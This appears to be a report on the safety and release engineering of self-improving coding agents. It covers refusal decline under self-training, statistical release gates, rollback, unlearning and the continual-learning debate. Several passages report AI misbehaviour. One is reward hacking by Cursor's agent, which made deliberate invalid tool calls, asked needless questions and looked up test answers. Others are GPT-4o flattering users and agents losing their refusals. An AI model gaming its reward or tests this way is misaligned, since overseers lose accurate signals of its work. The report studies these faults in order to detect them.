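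A model can become less safe as it keeps training on its own data. Shao and colleagues used Absolute Zero to train two 7-billion-weight models on tasks the models invented themselves. They tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses gradually fell. They found such declines even when the generated data contained nothing harmful. A separate computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites after it trained on tasks chosen to address its own failures.

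One of the 7-billion-parameter models was a base model, so it had not been trained as an assistant and had less safety behaviour to lose. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three models that had already been trained as assistants. They trained each for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, a form of GRPO that uses the model's own data, and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it refused.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
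|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Training with Absolute Zero had a similar effect. The models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps before the decline slowed and the rates settled. The damage may therefore have a limit, but a model that complies with more than a quarter of harmful requests is already unsafe to release.

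They also tested a way to prevent the decline. They first identified the internal features that most influenced refusals, less than 2% of the total. Turning these off in the Llama model lowered its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. They then penalized changes to the important features during training. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models gained about as much skill as without the penalty. The method also worked on a 9-billion-weight model and in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

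The penalty can make a model too cautious. In one test, Liu and colleagues report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, and 18% would be far too many for the firm. They also give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so anyone using the method would need to tune it.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent this kind of drift. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from software tasks for three rounds, then put those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate to only 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also examines how agents with fixed weights become less safe, including household agents that had gathered experience only from harmless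 tasks.

Refusal tests measure one kind of behaviour and may miss a change in what an agent is trying to achieve. There is reason to expect such changes when training continues after release. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks with the model's values in mind, remove those that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, training rewards the agent for doing well at whatever work its users give it. If the firm's agent wrote sales messages and learned from completed sales, for example, it might become more manipulative without anyone intending this.

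Lasting memory could make the problem worse. An agent might reach a conclusion about its goals during a long task, save it and reuse it later. If many copies share one memory or train one set of weights, the conclusion could spread to all of them.

Frequent training also lets developers correct faults sooner. If the firm sees its agent mislead a customer, it can add examples of honest behaviour to the next round, whereas a frozen model would keep the fault until its developer released a new version. The firm could also include a little safety training in every round. But current repairs may be incomplete. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

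Any estimate of how far goals will drift in practice is still a forecast. The LessWrong post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* acknowledges that the effects of continual learning are hard to predict because it largely doesn't exist yet in language models. For now, the most practical early sign of drift is a falling refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. The firm should measure this rate during training as well as afterwards, because the models Liu and colleagues tested lost most of their refusals early in training. It should also compare the agent's behavior with an older version's in situations where dishonesty would earn a better score.

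### Which results come from repeated rounds

These experiments repeat the learning process in different ways, so they are not equally good evidence about a self-growing agent.

| Experiment | What changed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, command-line tasks | Prompts and program | Two rounds |
| Shumailov and colleagues, Wikipedia text | Weights | Nine generations, each trained on the previous one's output |
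| Song and colleagues, code review | Weights | Repeated rounds of writing, selection and training |
| Tang and colleagues, text lessons | Memory | Lessons added one after another |
| Shao and colleagues, refunds | Memory | 100 simulated rounds |
| Shao and colleagues, coding strategies | Memory | Three rounds |
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | Weights | One run of 200 steps |
| Liu and colleagues, refusals | Weights | Runs of 500 steps, some up to 5,000 |
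| Harmless fine-tuning, insecure code and number sequences | Weights | A single round |

The self-training runs fall between a single round and a full cycle. The model writes new training data as its weights change, so a fault can feed back into training hundreds of times. But nobody releases or tests a version between steps, and no new work comes from real users. A release test might have stopped the decline in refusals, and real users might have introduced other faults.

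None of these experiments followed an agent's weights through dozens of releases on real work. Cursor runs this kind of cycle, but its reported gains come from a live comparison on Composer 1.5 and don't show how performance changed from round to round.

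## Testing, releasing and withdrawing each new version

When a training run ends, the firm has a candidate for version 8, while version 7 still does the daily work. The release procedure has six steps, and the checks that use the fewest resources come first.

1. The firm tests the new lesson. The candidate gets unfamiliar payments tasks without the manual page in its context, plus some near misses where the ordinary database command is correct. If it hasn't learned `migrate-safe`, there is no reason to go on.
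2. It tests old abilities, skill by skill, against version 7 and against an older reference version that never changes.
3. It runs safety tests, which include harmful requests, harmless requests that the agent should accept, and tasks where a dishonest answer would score better. An engineer also works with the candidate for a few hours.
4. It gives the candidate a small random share of live tasks, without telling developers which version they have, and compares how many patches they keep.
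5. It raises that share in stages, perhaps from 5% to 25% to everything, and waits at each stage.
6. It keeps version 7 ready to run, with the prompt, notes and program that went with it. Before the release, it also writes down which results will trigger a return to version 7.

A company can follow nearly all of these steps and still release a bad version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter its users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the test results and user feedback were good.

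OpenAI's update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A live comparison that also relies on users' approval is unlikely to catch this kind of fault, because a model that has learned to please people will do well on it. The firm should judge live work partly by a measure that isn't in its training reward. It should also test all its changes together, since each change in OpenAI's update had looked beneficial on its own.

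### How many tasks a test needs

If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an 80% pass rate, a score measured on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The score can easily be 3 points too high or too low, so a one-point loss is too small to detect. When the firm compares two versions on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, each version needs $8p(1-p)/0.01^2$ tasks, where $p$ is the pass rate, or 12,800.

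The firm needs fewer tasks if both versions run the same ones, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this method roughly halves the number of tasks needed on many benchmarks. Successive versions of an agent may be more alike than those pairs. If they get different results on only 6% of tasks, about 2,400 tasks are enough.

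Even then, the firm would miss a true one-point loss about half the time, because the measured loss is as likely to fall below one point as above it. Miller's formula for the number of tasks allows for this:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single task, and $\delta$ is the loss the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real loss at 80%.

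| Comparison | Tasks for one point at two standard errors | Tasks to catch a one-point loss 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 12,800 each | 25,100 each |
| Same tasks, typical pair of models | 6,400 | 12,600 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 6% | 2,400 | 4,700 |

Repeated attempts also help, since an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang gives an example with 500 software tasks and two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Analysing the runs separately showed no meaningful difference between them. Comparing them task by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from the models' own variation. If the firm's versions behaved similarly, about 560 tasks with 16 attempts each would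 be as informative as 6,400 tasks with one attempt each, which would save test tasks but not computing time.

Related tasks give less information than the same number of independent tasks. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Fifty of the firm's tests might likewise come from one payments module and pass or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also compares a model with itself, a check the firm can copy. If version 7 scores significantly worse than itself in much more than one comparison in 20, the firm's error bars are too narrow.

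Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version reveals small losses that add up. Ten releases in a row could each lose one percentage point and still pass a 500-task comparison with the previous version. Comparing version 17 with version 7, the fixed reference, on the same number of tasks would show a fall from 80% to 70%, almost four standard errors.

A finding of "no significant loss" is weak grounds for release if the test is small. Comparing results from two separate sets of 500 tasks would miss even a five-point loss about half the time. A better rule is to set a margin in advance, say two points, and release the candidate only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. If the test is too small, the interval will be too wide to meet this condition, and the firm will not release the candidate.

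### Why a test set wears out

Many self-improving agents keep a change whenever the test score rises. *PACE* (2026) points out that this rule also accepts changes that score higher by luck. A change that does nothing has almost a 50% chance of scoring higher, so 100 such changes would lead to nearly 50 releases. A stricter test that accepts each useless change only 5% of the time still has a 64% chance of accepting at least one out of 20.

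Reusing the same test tasks makes this worse. Part of each surviving version's score comes from luck on those particular tasks, so the score can rise even when the agent hasn't improved. Engineers unintentionally speed this up when they choose training records to fix specific test failures.

Several statistical methods try to keep a test set usable for longer. PACE uses a test that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the system that proposes changes only a pass or fail for each one, which reveals far less about the test set than exact scores would. Ten pass-or-fail decisions have at most 1,024 possible histories, and the method divides its allowed error among them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that controls false acceptances across rounds, and notes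 that PACE controls them within a single round. The paper reports higher final scores with its method.

Fresh tests are simpler, and the firm has enough new tasks to use them. It gets 10,000 a day, most of which come with software tests, though *PACE* objects that agents rarely have a steady supply of new tasks with known answers. Each week the firm can set aside several hundred tasks that arrived after it collected the training data, and run the candidate, version 7 and the reference version on all of them. The reference version shows whether the tasks have changed. If its score falls from 78% to 74% and the latest version's falls from 80% to 76%, this week's tasks were probably harder. Once the firm has decided, it can use those tasks for training. It still needs a permanent test set for rare skills that a week's work may not include.

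According to ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Cursor engineer, Cursor also retires tests on which its models score highly and writes harder ones. During public benchmarks, its models searched the code's version history for solutions and looked up copies of the tests online. Cursor now deletes the history and limits which sites the models can reach. The firm would need the same precautions for tests based on its own past bug fixes.

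Cursor also uses its newer models to grade its tests. This can improve the grading, but a change in scores caused by a new grader can be mistaken for a change in the agent. Whenever Cursor replaces a grading model, it should have the new one regrade the reference version.

### STABLE: accept, shrink or reject

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) automates the test of whether a model has kept its old abilities. It builds on SEAL, in which a model writes its own training text and learns one passage after another. Training on each passage produces a LoRA adapter, and a gate controls whether it is merged into the model's weights.

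1. The gate measures the harm $f$ that the adapter does on questions about earlier passages.
2. If $f$ is no greater than a limit $\epsilon$, the system merges the whole adapter.
3. Otherwise it searches for the largest scale $s$, between 0.1 and 1, at which $f(s \cdot W_{\text{LoRA}}) \le \epsilon$, and merges the adapter at that reduced strength.
4. If even a tenth of the adapter does too much harm, the system rejects it.

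Hoy and Celik tried three measures of harm: the drop in correct answers, the model's loss of confidence in its own answers, and the KL divergence from the earlier model. Loss of confidence is measured in bits per token, and a limit of 0.08 means that the model must stay about 95% as confident. They tested each measure with two limits on Qwen2.5-7B, in 12 runs of eight passages. In the table, "gain" is the average improvement over the untrained model across the eight passages, and "drift" is the final model's KL divergence from the original, in bits per token. The last column counts the gate's decisions.

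| Measure and limit | Gain in points | Drift | Merged / shrunk / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 7% drop | 5.0 | 1.39 | 43 / 41 / 0 |
| Correct answers, 10% drop | 4.1 | 1.46 | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | 2.7 | 1.35 | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits | 1.8 | 1.84 | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | 1.9 | 1.56 | 60 / 15 / 9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | −2.5 | 1.46 | 42 / 25 / 17 |

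Counting correct answers worked best, which makes sense because KL divergence also penalizes harmless changes. But the evidence is weak. The 40% improvement that Hoy and Celik report for the best result is the sum of the gains on eight passages. Scores on single passages had standard errors of about 5 to 10 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. Hoy and Celik also didn't run the same sequences without a gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting the gate prevented.

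A gate like this one limits how far the model drifts in each update, but not how far it drifts in total. The drift column shows that with the looser KL setting, the model ended 1.56 bits per token from where it started, although the gate allowed only 0.7 for each update. The firm would therefore need a second limit, measured from its reference version.

Shrinking an update is still useful when the firm wants neither to release the candidate as it is nor to discard a week's training. Shrinking reduces what the model newly learned as well as the damage, so the firm would have to repeat the payments tests on the shrunken version.

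### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live work with Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

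$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each checkpoint took 1.5 to 2 hours to release and collect data from. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together these figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer interruptions.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its full coding agent. Jackson and colleagues say its main advantage is that nobody has to simulate the user, who is much harder to imitate than the computer. The five-hour cycle described earlier is possible partly because most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of real engineering tasks from its own code.

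In the live comparison on Composer 1.5, the delay before responses fell by 10.3%, edits kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these results for its own product, without giving sample sizes, margins of error or the number of rounds. A five-hour cycle allows more than 30 releases a week, too many for a test to confirm that each one is harmless. ZenML's summary of the later talk says that Cursor runs extensive live comparisons between checkpoints, but the summary gives no new results.

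The agent also found two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. The agent learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. If a success earned 1, a failure earned −1, and the agent had a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

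The agent's second exploit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from its edits, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. This exploit was harder to see because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed the drop while monitoring the agent and changed the reward.

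In both cases the agent avoided a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, but that was appropriate because a bad suggestion is worse than none. A test of finished patches might miss either exploit, so the firm should track how often each version edits code, asks questions, makes invalid calls and gives up, and investigate any rate that changes quickly.

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another live comparison, a blind, randomized test at Google between the ordinary Gemini and a version fine-tuned for the company's engineers. With the fine-tuned model, engineers needed 23.14% fewer iterations per turn, accepted more of its code and kept more of that code. Some users found workarounds to get the fine-tuned model back, which suggests they preferred it but weakens the randomization. This was a single comparison with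 the base model, so it provides little evidence about repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chat models that Meta trained partly on conversations with users. In seven-day live comparisons, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline. The eighth did not, although the process also included offline tests, which is a good reason to test on live work as well. But these models were chat characters, and flattery could also raise engagement.

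The length of a live comparison depends on how the firm divides its traffic. Suppose developers keep 80% of patches, and the candidate gets 5% of the 10,000 daily tasks. After one day, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a ten-point fault would be obvious. A one-point difference would take about two weeks to reach two standard errors, or less than three days with an even split. The small first stage therefore protects users from a serious fault, and the firm can look for small losses once the candidate handles half the tasks. The comparison will take longer if each developer always gets the same version, because results from one developer are correlated.

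### Going back and tracing the fault

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The firm could restore version 7 faster than this if it keeps that version loaded, or if version 8 differs from it only by an adapter.

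After the firm restores the old weights, the training data still contains trajectories that version 8 produced while it was in use. These may carry version 8's fault, so the firm must keep them out of version 9's training data until it understands the cause.

A harmless fault spread this way at OpenAI. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. OpenAI found that responses written with the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for those that did not.

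The habit also appeared without the Nerdy setting. Some of the model's outputs had become examples for supervised fine-tuning, so later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit.

The investigators could find the cause because they could separate answers by setting and scores by reward. The firm should keep enough records to do the same:

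- for each version, the checkpoint it started from, the exact list of training records, the training settings, the test results, and the dates and share of its release;
- for each training record, the original task or document page, the version that wrote the attempt, the verifier and its version, and every score separately;
- for each live task, the versions of the weights, adapters, prompt, notes and program that handled it.

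The last item matters because several changes can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. Each affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. One change, an instruction to write more briefly, had passed several weeks of tests before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

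With these logs, an engineer can find the first version that shows a fault and see which records were new in it. The engineer can then test whether some of those records caused the fault by retraining without them. If the new records fall into 16 groups and one group causes the fault, four training runs are enough to find it, because each run leaves out half of the remaining suspect groups and shows whether the fault remains. This works less well if the fault depends on records from several groups, or if it appears in only some runs on the same records.

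### Removing one bad lesson

Even after finding the bad record, the firm can't tell which weights to change. Training on 1,500 records changes the weights in thousands of small steps, and each step starts from weights that the earlier ones have already changed. Later versions build on the result. If the firm subtracted version 8's update from version 12, the four later updates would remain, but they were computed for weights that included version 8's update.

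The reliable repair is to return to version 7, remove the bad records and anything later versions copied from them, and train again on the rest. The firm repeats one round if it finds the fault within a week, but has five rounds of data to clean and retrain on if it finds the fault at version 12.

The firm can instead correct a bad habit with further training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the step where the agent went wrong. It then applied self-distillation, much as in SDPO, to that step alone. This can change the agent's behavior, but it does not guarantee that the old lesson is gone.

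Unlearning has the same weakness, since it may only suppress a lesson. *SoK* (2025), a review, reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring the lesson back. A self-growing agent is fine-tuned every week, so a lesson the firm removed from version 12 could return in version 13 without anyone teaching it again.

Compression can also restore what unlearning removed. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. If a 4-bit version can store only steps of 0.1, it rounds a weight of 0.42 to 0.4. Unlearning might lower that weight to 0.38, which also rounds to 0.4, so compression erases the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes this mechanism. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion weights and found that 4-bit compression restored content even in models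 that had passed a removal test at full precision. Compression to 8 bits did no harm. No method achieved thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression all at once.

A newer method did better in its own tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression brought back almost none of the removed text from a set of books. On news articles, compression raised the score for word-for-word recall by 4.69 points, to 5.79, and the score for knowledge of the content by 9.43 points, to 28.80.

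The firm should therefore run every release test on the compressed model that its developers will use. If it has removed a lesson by unlearning, it should test every later version for that lesson before release.

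## How separate updates differ from continuous learning

Every test in the release procedure relies on version 8 staying the same after training, but a continuous learner never stops training. If the firm's agent learned continuously, Monday's failed payments task could change its weights within seconds, and a slightly different model would handle the next task. This agent would differ from one updated weekly in five ways: how soon a lesson takes effect, how many examples go into each change, whether one lesson can build on another within a task, who chooses what the agent learns, and whether there is a fixed version to test.

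### The delay before a lesson takes effect

Suppose the agent makes a particular error in 2% of its 10,000 daily tasks, or 200 times a day. If an update fixes the error after $D$ days, the agent repeats it about $200D$ times before then. In the last column, the firm also writes a note that prevents 90% of the repeats.

| Time until the update | Repeats without a note | Repeats with a note |
|---|---|---|
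| 5 hours | 42 | 4 |
| 1 week | 1,400 | 140 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 600 |

The real delay also includes training and testing. Suppose the firm starts training every Monday on the past week's tasks and releases the update two days later. An error that first appears just after the Monday cutoff lasts nine days and recurs 1,800 times, compared with two days and 400 times for one that appears just before the cutoff.

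A continuous learner could in principle stop repeating a mistake after the first error, but it still has to wait for feedback. The firm knows within minutes whether a patch passes its tests, but it needs a month to find out whether a developer keeps the patch that long. The learner can't use that second result until the month has passed, however quickly its weights can change.

When an agent learns faster, bad lessons also affect its work sooner. If an untested change broke 1% of an agent's 10,000 daily tasks and the firm noticed a day later, the agent would already have failed 100 tasks that it used to complete.

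### One example or many

The firm's weekly run draws on about 1,500 records, whereas a continuous learner may change its weights after a single one. With small training steps, this matters less than it seems. Suppose training takes a step of size $\eta$ on one example and then another on a second example. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients at the starting weights, the result is approximately

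$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\,g_1,$$

where $H_2$ describes how the second example's gradient changes as the weights move. One step on both examples together gives $\theta - \eta\,(g_1+g_2)$. The two results differ only by the last term, which becomes 100 times smaller when the steps are ten times smaller. A continuous learner with tiny steps therefore ends up almost where a batch would have taken it.

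But the model needs many tiny steps to learn a lesson. In the example at the start of the report, one step raised the chance of `migrate-safe` from 20% to 22%. The updates shrink as the model becomes more confident, so it would take roughly 80 such steps to reach 90%. To learn the command from one failure, the agent would have to take all 80 steps on the same example, with no old test repairs mixed in to protect its other abilities. This makes it hard to learn immediately without forgetting.

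Single examples are also more likely to mislead. With the example verifier and a true success rate of 40%, 14% of accepted attempts are wrong, and an immediate update on any of these would teach a wrong solution. The weekly run contains the same share of wrong attempts, but the firm can look for a common trick among them before training on them.

### Lessons that depend on earlier lessons

Some lessons make sense only after others. Suppose the firm has its own programming language, and the agent must learn the language's data types before its error handling, and error handling before it can write a safe database change. If each lesson had to be in the weights before the agent could learn the next, ten successive lessons would take ten weeks with weekly updates, or about two days with five-hour rounds. A continuous learner could in principle learn all ten during one long task.

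An agent with frozen weights can keep the early lessons in its context while it works on the later ones. People disagree about continuous learning mainly over whether that is enough for difficult material.

### Who chooses what the agent learns

The firm's engineers choose the records for each weekly run. A continuous learner needs a rule for choosing records as they arrive. Without one, it learns from whatever comes in, which gives users a lot of influence over it. As Transformer points out, bad actors could easily teach racism to a model that updated after every piece of feedback.

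Honest users could also cause harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses a request, and a user who replies that it is for an authorised security test. Most users who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. Suppose 5% of the users who say this are lying. They are also satisfied when the assistant gives in, so the reward never shows that anything went wrong.

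How training data is selected doesn't depend entirely on when the model trains. Cursor trains in separate rounds but turns users' reactions into rewards automatically, and a continuous learner could set doubtful lessons aside for a person to check. However, human review takes time, so the firm can't have a person carefully check a lesson and also have the model learn it immediately.

Choosing well what to learn from, without people, is still unsolved. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that existing methods rely on people to supply neatly packaged data. A system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

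### The case for a difference of degree

The gap in speed is already closing. Cursor's rounds take five hours, Self-Direction trains an adapter in about eight minutes, and Doc-to-LoRA produces one in less than a second. Ordinary model releases have also become more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later (Last Week in AI, 2026). But a developer can release models often without training any of them on their predecessors' work, so the short interval isn't evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol had learned from a week of use.

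Between updates, an agent can carry many lessons forward in its context. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out their rules and goals. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test program and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The difference probably came from the preserved reasoning, which the model could use without new training. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this kind of learning through notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

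But frequent retraining doesn't do everything that context does. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a developer that collects successful work from a coding agent each month and trains the next model on it. This improves the model's "world model", its general understanding of how things work, but not its "world state", its record of what is happening now. Version 8 might have learned how database migrations usually go but have no record that the refunds migration is half finished. The author calls monthly retraining a "bandaid" because people can both compress their experience into general understanding and recall particular events. At the firm, a project log could supply the missing state, as long as the agent finds the right entry.

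### The case for a difference of kind

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that no amount of context can substitute for changing the weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. An agent can use a note to keep track of where a table has moved, but no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years in a profession would. Byrnes thinks discussions of language models focus too much on lost information. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also observes that the field largely treats continual learning as context management.

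His main argument is a thought experiment.

1. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data and train the model on the rest.
2. They freeze the weights and put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the context.
3. They ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, and ask the model to develop the ideas further.

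Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A language model chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed series of layers, each of which uses the results of the layers below it. A model with 60 layers can therefore take at most 60 such steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If getting from no knowledge of matrices to an understanding of eigenvectors takes more steps than that, the model still can't understand the chapter on eigenvectors when it has to write something. A student can't understand the chapter at first either, but her brain changes as she studies, and a few weeks later she can read it already knowing what matrices are.

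One reply is that written reasoning lifts this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens allow up to 60,000 sequential steps. The model could write a plain explanation of matrices and then use it while working on matrix multiplication. A language model also stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and these could partly replace updated weights.

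Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text for it to read, like the textbook. To choose each token, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so its notes are as unfamiliar to it as the book was. If the model couldn't understand eigenvectors from any textbook in a single pass, it couldn't understand them from its own notes either. Storing results from earlier tokens doesn't solve this, because an early layer can use only what early layers computed for those tokens. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the written text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers inside a layer.

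His critics agree that current models are bad at this kind of learning. They think reinforcement learning might teach a model to write several versions of an explanation to suit its own early layers, and to go back when one doesn't help. They also doubt that an agent often needs to learn a whole new field, because its original training covered so many.

According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. He accepts that context can imitate a few steps of real learning, so the disagreement is about how many steps it can imitate. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that it can imitate enough for an agent to master an unfamiliar environment, but such an environment probably requires far fewer layers of new ideas than a branch of mathematics does.

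The firm could run a small version of the test with its in-house language by giving version 7 the whole manual and asking questions that need one, three or six connected concepts. If the agent handles each concept correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should answer about 74% of the six-concept questions correctly. If it scores much lower than that, but scores well after training on the same manual, the result would support Byrnes's view.

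Byrnes's argument is about frozen weights, so it doesn't count against a cycle of retraining. When a reader suggested letting a model learn in context and then training it on the results, Byrnes said that if this worked, the learning would come from the code that assembles the data and runs the training in a loop. The firm's cycle is such a loop, so on his account the system learns once per round, although version 7 learns nothing lasting between rounds. Another reader suggested treating the whole line of versions as the learner, with its developers as part of the process.

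Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. In reply to an example from mathematics, he pointed out that the system had relied on a proof checker, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. The firm's cycle isn't closed, because tests, manuals and developers all bring in outside information. His doubt applies more to work that can't be checked.

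### A world too large for any fixed model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, the "big world hypothesis". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders of the company Oak Lab say that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Sutton even objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

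One argument for continual updating is that the world changes. If 1% of the firm's rules changed every week, a model trained four weeks ago would be out of date on about 4% of them, and one trained a year ago on about 41%. Continual updating could help even if nothing changed, because an agent that can't represent everything may do better by adapting to the part of the world it is dealing with. If the firm's agent worked on payments in March and on a mobile app in April, it could use its limited capacity for each in turn.

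This conflicts with the usual aim of preventing forgetting. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) identify a widespread, often unstated assumption that a lifelong learner should retain everything and perform nearly as well as a model trained on all its tasks together. In a big world, that may be impossible, or a poor use of the model's capacity. An agent might be right to let its payments skills fade in April, although the firm should keep the March checkpoint in case the work returns.

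The hypothesis is a good argument for frequent updates, but it doesn't rule out separate ones. If the firm's rules change over weeks, weekly training and dated notes can keep up with them.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The EntiGraph results are evidence against rejecting it entirely, because generated text clearly helped a model learn from existing documents. The objection is stronger for things nobody has written down, such as how a new customer's system behaves, which an agent can't learn from any number of rewritten manuals.

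Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, agrees that learning throughout a system's existence matters but argues that researchers focused on the wrong obstacles. Forgetting and loss of plasticity looked severe partly because earlier experiments used small networks. Developers now train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage badly damaged the results of the one before. Apparent forgetting can also be shallow. In some experiments, the earlier layers still contained information about old tasks, and retraining the output layers restored the old abilities fairly easily.

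One reason larger models forget less is that training on different tasks pushes their weights in less similar directions. The overlap between two directions ranges from 0, for directions at right angles, to 1, for identical ones. Two random directions typically overlap by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. That is 0.1 with 100 weights and 0.01 with 10,000. Real tasks share skills, so their directions aren't random, but the same tendency appears in experiments with wider networks.

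Making models larger has not solved forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused heavy forgetting in the 8-billion-weight model that Chen and colleagues tested, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Sutton is even more optimistic than Lampinen, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units, which mainly helps a network keep its ability to learn. It is a separate question whether the same ideas can protect old abilities in a large language model.

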